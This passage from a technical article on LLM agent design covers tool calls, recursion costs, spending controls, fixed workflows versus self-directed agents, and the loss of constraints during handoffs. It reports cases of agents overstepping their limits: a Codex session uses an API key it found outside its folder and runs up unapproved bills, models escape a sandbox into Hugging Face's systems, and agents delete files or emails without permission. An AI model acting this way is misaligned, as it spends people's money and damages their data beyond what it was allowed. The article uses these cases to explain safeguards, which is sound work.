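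Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input, because the model might otherwise keep calling tools without answering. It therefore couldn't look up today's date and then use it in a search. The training data also contained no examples of such chained calls. The model made calls without regard to how much computation they required.

### Three degrees of freedom

Current models make many calls in a row, and developers can give them more or less freedom in designing those calls:

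| The model | What people have fixed | Where the scaffold can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among fixed tools | Every tool and its arguments | At each request |
| Writes code that combines tools | The tools, but not the number or order of calls | Before the code runs and at each tool request |
| Writes new tools | The environment in which the code runs | At the boundary of that environment |

Choosing among fixed tools becomes harder as their number grows. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which the definitions of 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before a conversation begins. The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's remedy is a search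 tool that loads definitions only when Claude needs them. In internal tests with large collections of tools, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent.

Code is useful when many calls follow the same pattern. Suppose a manager wants to know which of 20 employees have exceeded their travel budgets. If Claude requests each person's expenses separately, more than 2,000 lines of expenses end up in its context. It can instead write a short program that fetches the expenses, adds them up and returns only the names of those who overspent. Anthropic found that this approach reduced average token use by 37 per cent on complex research tasks.

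The benefit of writing code depends on the job. When Anthropic tested it on customer service conversations that needed only one or two calls per turn, the scores didn't change and the cost rose by about 8 per cent. A program saves little if the model has to read each result before choosing the next call.

Codex has a tool that applies the same idea to worker calls. Each request includes a table name and a template such as "Review {path} owned by {owner}", and the scaffold starts one worker for each row. In OpenAI's example, the user provides the template, but a model could also write it.

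A model can also write its own tools. With Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude can run system commands, install software packages and create files in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. If a job involves an outdated file format, for example, Claude could write a converter and use it for the rest of the job. Nobody has written a schema for the converter or tested it, so the only firm limit on it is which files, networks and passwords it can reach from the sandbox.

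### The cost of recursion

Costs can grow quickly when calls are able to start further calls. Suppose every call may start five more, and the original call is at depth 0. By depth 4, the total can reach

$$1 + 5 + 5^2 + 5^3 + 5^4 = 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

In general, with $b$ new calls from each call and a maximum depth of $d$, the total is

$$\frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

The last level accounts for 625 of the 781 calls, so a depth limit of 3 would reduce the total to 156, and a limit of 1 would reduce it to 6. Allowing each call to make six new calls instead of five would raise the total from 781 to 1,555. At two cents per call, 781 calls cost $15.62. That may be acceptable once, but a service that received a thousand such requests would pay $15,620.

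This is the maximum, and most runs stay far below it. If each call started 1.2 others on average, the expected total down to depth 4 would be only about 7. But when Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5 use two levels of recursion on OOLONG, a test that requires classifying nearly every line of a long text, the average cost per question was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Since no cost can be below zero, a spread that wide means a few runs cost many times the average. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of "exploding sub-call costs" to future work.

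By default, Codex lets the main agent start subagents but does not let those subagents start their own. OpenAI warns that with a higher depth limit, a broad instruction to delegate can lead to repeated rounds of new agents. Codex also has a default limit of six open agents at once, but this does not limit the total because new agents can start when others finish.

### Two unexpected bills

Calls can also become expensive without any recursion. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with the username dev112 describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions, each instructed to keep working until its share was complete. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, but one of them wrote Python programs that sent the work to OpenAI's API, which charges by the token. The programs took the API key from a settings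 file for the developer's own application, a few folders above the one the session was working in.

The programs had options for the provider (OpenAI or Google), the model to call, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the output limit, which was 24,000 tokens by default. With these options, the model could now design a complete API call, although nobody had agreed to pay for it.

OpenAI recorded 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, costing about $453. The average request cost 24 cents, so no single one would have stood out. Google also charged for some calls, but the developer could not determine how much because the application used the same key. OpenAI's bill for the month was $812.47, despite a $600 spending limit.

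The developer had told the sessions not to use the ChatGPT website but had not thought to forbid the paid API. Codex's request log contained none of these calls, because separate Python processes had made them. The developer found the calls on the billing page.

The billing records are strong evidence of the spending, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such programs as API use. The cause is less certain. According to the post, the session wrote the programs because it had reached its subscription limit. But going by the line numbers cited in the post, the programs appear at the start of the session's transcript and the limit message at the end, so the session may have started using the API before it reached the limit.

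In another case, described in *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), the agent was following a project prompt that Codex had written. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project after a software fault erased its chats. While Albergotti was travelling, the agent reviewed the same data over and over. OpenAI charged for $5 of credit more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under $500. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the project's prompt "too literally". A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, but a limit on automatic payments would have stopped the charges whatever the cause.

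### Limits outside the model

A list of allowed tools is the simplest limit, because the scaffold can refuse any request for a tool that isn't on the list. This offers little protection if an allowed tool can run any program. The Codex session needed only the ability to write and run scripts, which a coding agent normally has.

A sandbox restricts what those scripts can reach, if it has no gaps. In the post, the developer recalls a much more serious incident from the same month, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from a misconfigured sandbox during an OpenAI security test. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

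Checking arguments against a schema catches requests with the wrong form. In Anthropic's example of a tool for support tickets, the schema accepts only four levels of priority. But it defines the due date as text, so both "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" pass. Anthropic found that adding sample requests to tool definitions raised Claude's accuracy with complicated arguments from 72 to 90 per cent, though the samples do not block bad requests.

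A request can also be harmful even when it has the right form. The database tool requires only a text field called "sql", so a command to delete the sales table would fit the schema just as a query about revenue would. Anthropic's strict mode, which makes a model's arguments match the schema, is not available for tools that Claude calls from code. The developer's program still receives each request and can check it before running it.

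Narrow credentials can prevent that deletion. If the scaffold connects to the database with a read-only password, the command fails however the model words it. The Codex session could not have spent money through a key it could not read. If an agent needs a paid service, the developer can create a separate key with its own budget, which also makes it clear who spent what. However, narrow credentials don't prevent misuse of the access they grant. A read-only password may still expose private records, and an agent can waste an entire $50 budget.

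Budgets are most reliable when a program checks them before each call. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) shows how to do this by reserving the most that the next call could cost:

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{in}}\, c_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{max}}\, c_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input tokens, $n_{\text{max}}$ is the output limit, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices in dollars per million tokens, with the highest rate that could apply to the input. In OpenAI's example, which uses invented prices, a support ticket has a budget of two cents. A request has 1,200 input tokens at $8 per million and an output limit of 250 tokens at $20 per million:

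$$R = \frac{1{,}200 \times 8 + 250 \times 20}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0146$$

The first reply costs one cent. A second could cost 1.46 cents, but only one cent remains, so the program stops before sending the request. The calculation depends on the output limit, which is a good reason not to let the model choose that limit freely. With the 24,000-token limit from the Codex programs, the program would have to reserve 49 cents for the same request.

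This controller covers only token costs, not extra charges for services such as web search. It also covers only the calls that pass through it, so a script with its own key would bypass it. Workers that share a budget also need a common record of it, or two of them could reserve the same money. Account-wide limits cover more but may take effect too late. OpenAI warns that project spending limits may not take effect immediately and that alerts do not stop requests. The developer's $600 limit applied to the whole organisation but did not stop the spending in time.

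Depth limits prevent the growth from 6 calls to 781, but they don't stop a loop from making 1,917 calls one after another without any nesting. Developers therefore also need to limit the total number of calls or the total cost. They should also check which settings the model can override. In the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user explains that Codex fixes the maximum number of simultaneous subagents, but the lead model can override the default reasoning effort when it starts a subagent.

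Human approval is most valuable before actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting files without a backup, but frequent requests slow the work down. Codex originally offered a default mode with many approval requests and a full-access mode without them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary.

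Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that Codex had deleted some users' home directories, which contain their personal files. This happened most often in full-access mode without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the directory's location, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A person asked to approve the deletion could have stopped it, but only if they noticed that `HOME` still pointed to the real directory.

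Approval is also less informative when the model writes code, because permission to run one script can cover every call the script makes. The Codex session stopped at its subscription limit and let the developer choose between waiting and paying, but the Python programs had no such step. Someone in the thread suggested that Codex should ask before switching from a subscription to paid calls, and that each approval should cover a fixed sum for the task, since people tend to click through repeated warnings.

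## Fixed chains and self-written tasks compared

Limits on calls and spending make it safer to let a model design its own tasks, but a developer must still decide whether a job needs that freedom. Many systems with self-written tasks have outperformed a single plain model call. Most of these results don't establish whether the developer or the model should write the prompts, because the systems also had more tokens, more tools or more careful design.

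### What a fair test holds equal

A fair test gives every system the same model, tools, token budget and amount of tuning. The budget matters because a model often does better when it writes more before answering, however the calls are organised. Tools can matter even more. In Suzgun and Kalai's system, most of the gain came from Python.

Tuning effort is easy to overlook when researchers spend weeks improving their own system but run its rivals with default prompts, as they may do. Automated design has the same problem. *FlowMAS* (2026) compares methods that search for a good workflow before anyone uses it. On one set of programming problems, a method called ADAS used 84.5 million tokens for this search, 220 times as many as FlowMAS. A comparison that counts only the tokens used to answer questions would leave out the search tokens.

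The gain from self-written tasks can be split into parts. Let $S_{\text{plain}}$ be the score of a plain call, $S_{\text{equal}}$ the score of one agent with the same tokens and tools as the full system, $S_{\text{chain}}$ the score of a human-written chain with those resources, and $S_{\text{self}}$ the score when the model writes the tasks:

$$S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{plain}} = (S_{\text{equal}} - S_{\text{plain}}) + (S_{\text{chain}} - S_{\text{equal}}) + (S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{chain}})$$

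Suppose the four scores are 50, 62, 64 and 65 per cent. The system with self-written tasks beats the plain call by 15 points, but 12 of these come from tokens and tools, 2 from dividing the job, and only 1 from letting the model write the tasks. That last point could come from the model's choice of steps, its wording of the prompts, or both. A researcher could separate the two by keeping the model's plan and having a person rewrite each prompt.

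Matching the token budgets of two designs takes some care. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) sets out a way to do it for decisions about value added tax. The researchers choose one multi-agent design before looking at the main results and measure its average token use per case. They then give the undivided baseline longer instructions, more examples and more room for reasoning until its use is within 10 per cent of that figure. They do this on separate development cases, and if the match is worse on the test cases, they report the difference without readjusting the baseline.

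### Agentless and software repair

Software repair has attracted both kinds of design. SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 real problems from GitHub projects, mostly bugs. In 2024 most systems for it were agents, in which the model chose when to search, edit or run tests. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a fixed chain instead:

1. The model reads the problem and a list of the project's files, and picks the suspicious ones. A text search adds others.
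2. It reads the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones.
3. It reads their code and picks places to edit. The scaffold repeats this step to get four sets of places.
4. It writes ten patches for each set.
5. It writes tests that reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs these and the project's own tests, and submits the most common patch among those that do best.

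With GPT-4o, the chain solved 32.0 per cent of the problems at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent, a self-directing system, solved 18.3 per cent with the same model and cost $2.53. The best open-source agent, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 30.7 per cent, and another, Moatless, solved 24.7 per cent for $0.14. Several commercial systems did better than the chain, solving up to 43.0 per cent.

This test was not controlled, because Xia and colleagues took the other systems' scores from a leaderboard and from papers, so budgets and tuning differed. They also compared versions of their own chain on the same 300 problems, which may have favoured the settings they kept. The chain solved 80 problems with one patch per set of places and 96 with ten, so some of its accuracy came from repeated attempts.

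The study is more convincing on how easily developers can find a faulty step. Because every problem went through the same steps, Xia and colleagues could measure how often the right material survived each one:

| After this step | Problems still on course (%) |
|---|---|
| The right files are in the selection | 81.7 |
| The right classes and functions are in the selection | 58.3 |
| The right places are in at least one of the four sets, taken together | 56.3 |
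| At least one of the 40 patches is correct | 42.0 |
| The submitted patch is correct | 32.0 |

The largest loss, 23 points, came in choosing classes and functions, so a developer would start there. The location figures are approximate because some bugs can be fixed in more than one place. There is no such table for an agent's run, which could take 30 or 40 turns in an order the agent chooses. Xia and colleagues point out that it is hard to find the turn where a run went wrong.

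Models have since become much better at choosing their own steps. OpenAI used Agentless to report GPT-4o's and o1's coding results, but current coding tools let the model direct the work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran eight newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as self-directing agents on SWE-bench Verified, a later, cleaner set of problems. The agents solved 52.2 per cent on average. This removes the reason Xia and colleagues gave for avoiding agents, that the models of 2024 planned badly and were easily confused. It doesn't show that agents now beat a good chain, because the problems and models were different and there was no fixed chain to compare with.

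### One agent or a lead model with workers

Software repair was one of six tests in Kim and colleagues' study, whose main subject was when several agents do better than one. They ran 260 combinations of test, model and design, with the same tools and task prompts throughout. One of the designs was a lead model with workers. The table gives average success rates in per cent:

| Test | Single agent | Lead model with workers |
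|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 |

Across the six tests, the single agent averages 45.5 per cent and the lead model 44.0, but the lead model did much better in financial analysis and much worse in Minecraft. In financial analysis, one worker could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

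Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a useful warning, but their own results include exceptions. On command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded well under 45 per cent of the time, and the lead model still did worse than it. The statistical support for the threshold also weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six tests. How well a job divides into parts explains the results in the table better than the single agent's success rate does.

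The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Kim and colleagues report matching reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per attempt. They also report that the single agent had nearly the same success rate as the lead model but roughly three times as much success per token. These two figures can't be counting the same tokens, so the match probably left out some of the text that the agents exchanged.

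Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used a simpler setting. Their questions required several linked facts, and the models had no tools. One design gave the whole budget for reasoning to a single call. In another, a planner wrote a series of steps for the question, each step received an equal share of the budget, and a final call combined the results. A third had two models answer and criticise each other. These are the average percentages of correct answers for four models on two sets of questions:

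| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single call | Planner's steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, no design produced useful reasoning. From 500 upwards, the single call had the best average and often used fewer tokens. At a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about half as much visible reasoning in a single call as across the planner's steps. Of 1,175 harder questions, the single call alone was right on 124 and the planner's steps alone on 72. The planner's steps considered about twice as many names and places, which sometimes turned up the answer but more often led away from the question.

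Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything available to the single call, and $M$ the messages that one step passes to the next. Then

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the messages come only from $C$, they can't contain more information about the answer than $C$ does. An ideal model would therefore do at least as well with the full context. The theorem applies equally to handoffs in a human-written chain.

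The theorem has two practical limits. First, real models don't use a long or confusing context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the words with random ones, the planner's steps did better than the single call, though the single call stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. Second, the theorem doesn't apply when workers fetch new information, such as a company filing that was not in $C$. This helps explain why delegation did so well in financial analysis.

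### Fixed workflows with the same model and tools

In the single-agent and lead-model systems above, a model chooses the steps. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) also tested workflows in which people had fixed the roles and their order. All the systems used GPT-4.1 and had the same tools on each test. Fu and colleagues ran them three times on 3,302 tasks from ten tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions, and once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files.

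| System | Ten tests (%) | Tokens per task | GAIA (%) | Tokens per GAIA task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 23,700 | 37.6 | 460,000 |
| EvoAgent (evolving prompts) | 79.7 | 30,000 | 36.4 | 1,574,000 |
| ChatEval (fixed roles) | 74.9 | 103,000 | 38.2 | 1,887,000 |
| LLM-Debate (fixed roles) | 74.7 | 33,000 | 37.0 | 415,000 |
| Jarvis (fixed stages, flexible tasks) | 69.3 | 8,700 | 46.7 | 332,000 |
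| CAMEL (fixed roles) | 68.6 | 7,700 | 39.4 | 469,000 |
| AutoGen (fixed roles) | 67.9 | 11,600 | 35.8 | 383,000 |

EvoAgent was the only system to beat the single agent on the ten tests, and it did so in all three runs. About two thirds of its net gain came from one test, a set of hard reasoning problems. On GAIA it used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent and solved two fewer tasks.

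The fixed workflows did poorly, but they were general designs for debate and discussion, not chains that an expert had written for a particular test, like Agentless. They were also limited by number of steps rather than given equal token totals. A fixed order doesn't protect a correct answer by itself. In 371 school maths problems from one run, ChatEval's final output replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one 36 times and did the reverse only 6 times.

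Fu and colleagues also tried Claude Code with GPT-4.1 on GAIA, letting it create agents and assign their roles during each task. It solved 66.7 per cent of the tasks, using about 53,000 tokens per task. The scaffold and its limits were different, so the result is weak evidence about self-written tasks. The 20-point lead over the next system shows how much a scaffold can matter, so a test that changes both the scaffold and the author of the prompts can't separate their effects.

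*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) comes closest to comparing a human plan with a model's own decisions. It compares two systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. People designed every stage of one, while in the other the model decided when to search and whether to search again. Neither was better overall. The model-directed system worked well for recognising what users wanted in a well-defined subject and for rewording their questions into searches. The fixed system was more reliable with broad or noisy subjects, and its separate ranking stage was better at selecting the most useful documents. The model-directed system cost up to 3.6 times as much as the fixed one.

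Dividing a job can still be worth the extra time and tokens. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), models had to describe factory scheduling problems mathematically and write code to solve them. Both the description and the code were right in 14.8 per cent of runs with a direct call, 33.3 per cent with a single agent and 59.3 per cent with a workflow of several agents. The workflow took 43 per cent more time and used 66 per cent more tokens than the single agent. Most of its advantage came from fewer coding errors, which a program can detect by running the code. No single agent was tested with as much time and as many tokens as the workflow, so it's unclear how much the division itself contributed.

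### Delay and variation between runs

The delay of a sequential chain is easy to estimate. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds up the expected time $T_i$ of each step:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[T_i]$$

Three ten-second calls in sequence take about 30 seconds. When a model decides the steps, the number of calls, $n$, may differ each time it gets the same question. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7.2 turns for a single agent and 27.7 for a lead model with workers. The work grows by the same factor as the number of turns, but the delay may grow less because some turns can run in parallel.

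An average success rate can also hide inconsistency between attempts at the same task. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) describes a system in which a program specifies part of an agent's behaviour. On 114 simulated customer service tasks for a phone company, the system succeeded in 81.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 60.8 per cent for an ordinary agent. The gap was wider when a task counted only if all four attempts succeeded, with rates of 71.9 and 47.4 per cent. On 50 airline tasks, the single-attempt rates were identical and the four-attempt rates were 60 and 58 per cent. Fixing part of the procedure can therefore make results much more consistent, but it doesn't always do so.

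Consistency matters most when nobody checks each result. A company that automates refunds may prefer a system that handles the same 70 per cent of cases correctly every time to one that averages 75 per cent but fails on different cases each day. With the first system, the company can learn which cases to send to a person.

A fixed order also makes repairs easier, as the Agentless table showed. Developers of self-directing systems depend on good records instead. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives Anthropic's research system as an example. When its answers were poor, the developers needed evidence from its runs to work out which part to change.

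### Anthropic's advice on choosing

Anthropic recommends workflows, in which code sets the path, for well-defined tasks that need predictable results. It recommends agents, which direct themselves, for open-ended problems where the number of steps is unpredictable, but warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Before using either, it advises developers to try the simplest solution, which is often a single call with relevant documents and a few examples.

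The studies support starting with a simple approach. Tran and Kiela's single call did best on average at every useful budget, and five of the six more elaborate systems in Fu and colleagues' main test did worse than one agent. But a simple approach can also be inadequate, as in the factory scheduling results, where the direct call failed in 85 per cent of runs.

The evidence for workflows on well-defined tasks is reasonable, but there is less of it. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), about assigning customs codes to goods, argues that when the stages of a task are known and stable, fixing them reduces variation, makes debugging easier and gives tighter control of costs. The phone company results fit the claim about variation, and the document study fits the one about cost. Customs classification, invoice processing and the earlier example of sorting customer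 comments are good candidates for workflows because the same steps recur thousands of times, which justifies the effort of designing them.

Agentless beat most agents at software repair, even though a fixed path should fail at open-ended work and Anthropic gives software repair as an example of a job for agents. Xia and colleagues had found that locating the bug, repairing it and testing the repair was a sequence that suited most bugs, even though each bug was different. So whether a chain suits a task depends on whether the developer can predict the *kinds* of steps, not their content. A chain has more trouble when a finding changes what kind of step should come next, as when a suspected bug turns out to be a misconfigured server.

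For systems that direct themselves, Anthropic's two categories also leave out the choice between a single agent and a lead model with workers, which made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' tests. A lead model with workers suits jobs with independent parts, such as researching a company from several sources, while a single agent suits jobs in which each step changes the situation for the next.

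### Mixed designs

Developers don't have to choose one method for a whole job. A fixed outer chain can contain a step in which a model writes its own tasks. Suppose a heating company receives a complaint that a repair has failed twice:

```
1. CODE   Copy the email and the customer's repair history.
2. CALL   Rate the urgency (fixed template).
3. AGENT  Find out why the repair failed. Write any tasks
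          needed. Limits: 10 calls, read-only access.
4. CODE   Check that every repair it cites is in the history.
5. CALL   Draft a reply from the findings (fixed template).
```

Only the third step is open-ended, because the cause might be a faulty part, a wrong diagnosis or an unsuitable boiler. The scaffold passes the original email to every step that needs it, so the agent can't leave it out. If the reply is wrong, a developer can see immediately whether the findings from step 3 were wrong. But tracing a fault within that step is as hard as in any other agent.

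Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern is also a mixture. A lead model writes the tasks, but code fixes the sequence of planning, delegating and combining. Anthropic classes it as a workflow, even though people don't define the subtasks in advance.

Jarvis, in Fu and colleagues' comparison, has a similar structure. It always plans, selects models, carries out the tasks and writes a response, but the tasks depend on the question. On GAIA it solved 77 of 165 tasks, 15 more than the single agent, and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. With a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, Jarvis did worse than the single agent, solving 26.1 per cent of the tasks against 30.9 per cent. It also trailed by 7 points on the ten other tests, many of which were short questions that needed no plan. Both GAIA results come from single runs, so combining fixed stages with self-written tasks is promising for long research tasks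 but unproven as a general rule.

The boundary between the two parts can move over time. If the heating company's records show that the agent nearly always checks the part number, the engineer's notes and the boiler's age, a developer can turn those checks into fixed templates and keep the agent for complaints the checks don't explain.

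## How the original task gets lost, distorted or replaced

If the heating company's scaffold did not copy the customer's email, the agent would have to pass the task on in its own words and could change it. It might leave out a constraint, reduce a requirement to a passing remark, or replace the customer's request with text from a web page.

### A prompt that shrank to 122 tokens

A prompt can also lose nearly everything at once. The earlier arithmetic left this out, because it assumed that a constraint has the same small chance of disappearing at each handoff. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AppWorld, a test in which an agent completes tasks with simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing method that adds a text of useful strategies to the prompt. At each step, a model rewrote the whole text to include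 new lessons.

| | Length of the text (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the text | 0 | 63.7 |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |

In a single rewrite, a model cut more than 99 per cent of the text added to an agent's prompt. The agent's accuracy fell to 6.6 points below that of an agent with no added text. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. One case can't show how often it happens, but they argue that any method in which a model rewrites a long text in full runs the same risk.

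Their remedy, ACE (short for Agentic Context Engineering), never requires a model to reproduce the old text. It stores the strategies as a list of short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one call draws lessons from the agent's work and another turns them into entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. An update might look like this:

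```
ADD     id 48: "Song lists come in pages. Read every page
        before counting."
UPDATE  id 12: helpful 7 -> 8
```

ACE's small edits leave all other entries unchanged. On AppWorld's normal test set, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3 per cent over two measures of success without any added text, 56.9 per cent with a version of ACE that rewrote the full text, and 70.3 per cent with small edits. So the small edits account for 13.4 of the 17 points that ACE gained.

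The drawback is the prompt's length. ACE used about 366,000 input tokens per AppWorld task, compared with 169,000 for a prompt from GEPA, the search method described earlier. The extra cost was smaller than this suggests, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that ACE's released code only appends entries and doesn't prune them effectively, and therefore limited the list to 100 entries in its experiments.

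Small edits protect only the lessons already on the list. *Combee* (2026) reports that when many lessons arrive together, the model that writes the entries tends to keep generic lessons, even though its prompt asks for specific ones. The list can also preserve mistakes. When ACE learned to label financial terms as it went along, without being given the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 67.3 per cent.

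### Rules that vanish while the work continues

Developers may not notice when a constraint is lost, because this may not lower the score the way losing a strategy usually does. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails to delete, on the condition "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, a model replaced it with a summary, and a scripted user then told the agent to carry on. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before the summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards.

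The summary kept the condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the condition was missing. In the other 47 it deleted no emails, so a developer who watched only the agent's actions would not have noticed that the condition was missing.

In a larger set of tests, mostly with open models, summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of such constraints. Wang and colleagues then added a separate step that listed the constraints and attached the list to each summary, which kept more than 90 per cent of them.

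Stronger models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on rebuilding existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet, and no submitting work derived from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Roughly a third of the rules therefore survived ten summaries, but only about 2 per cent would have if each summary had dropped a random third of those remaining. Some rules seem much less likely to be lost than others, or some models much better at keeping them, and the models did differ a lot.

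Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they summarised the conversation early and often or late and rarely. An agent that forgets its progress can reopen its files, but it can't recover the rules that way because they existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build.

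Details of a task can also get lost when one model delegates work to another. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead model built AI applications and passed the coding to a worker that received only what the lead model wrote. In 29 of 292 builds, the lead model had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Among applications for compliance review, the affected builds scored an average of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest.

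A fixed chain can lose details in the same way, like the customer's unanswered phone call, but not the rules in its templates.

Loss is fairly easy to find in a log. A drop in prompt length from 18,282 tokens to 122 stands out on a graph. To find a missing constraint, a developer has to list the user's constraints and look for each one in every prompt. The search should allow for rewording, since "ask before deleting" would preserve most of the condition about the emails.

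### Requirements that become remarks

Checking whether a handoff mentions a constraint can miss a change in how binding the constraint is. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that wants to send a document to an outsider. A reviewer finds that the required security approval is missing, so nobody may send the document yet. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality. The next agent acknowledges the gap and tries to send the document anyway.

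In each of the 1,296 main trials, a model had first identified such an obstacle correctly. When the handoff stated the obstacle directly, it always survived and no agent chose a forbidden action. Compression over several simulated handoffs weakened or removed 97.2 per cent of obstacles, and agents then chose a forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of trials. Handoffs that deferred the matter to whoever was responsible for it weakened fewer obstacles (76.7 per cent) but led to forbidden actions in more trials (60.8 per cent).

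These rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers set up each kind of handoff deliberately and the agents' instructions said a caveat alone was no reason to stop. The repairs are more informative. When Sun and colleagues restored the full description of the obstacle to damaged handoffs, recognition rose from 6.2 to 99.2 per cent and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 per cent to zero.

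The explicit label blocking the action mattered most. In a related test, adding only this label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4 per cent. A handoff should therefore include "do not send yet" as well as "approval is missing".

Telling the agent to check its authorisation before acting also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6 per cent. But 95.3 per cent of the handoffs still contained a weakened obstacle, so another agent that read the same handoff without this instruction could still take a forbidden action.

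Information can also change on its way back to a lead model. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead model that sent a worker to the World Bank's website for figures on economic growth. The site's rules for automated visitors prevented the worker from opening a page, and a lead model has no record of such a failure unless the worker reports it. In another case, a worker correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the lead model dated it to 2022 and rejected the answer. Telling workers to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

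### When a subtask displaces the goal

An agent can also keep its instructions in full but gradually stop following them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this *goal drift* in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards profit, though none contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

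The drift score compares two runs:

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks in a run without pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which happens when the agent fails to sell unsuitable stocks it already holds.

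The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a prompt that only stated the goal, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt to ignore the competing aim completely reduced the drift significantly.

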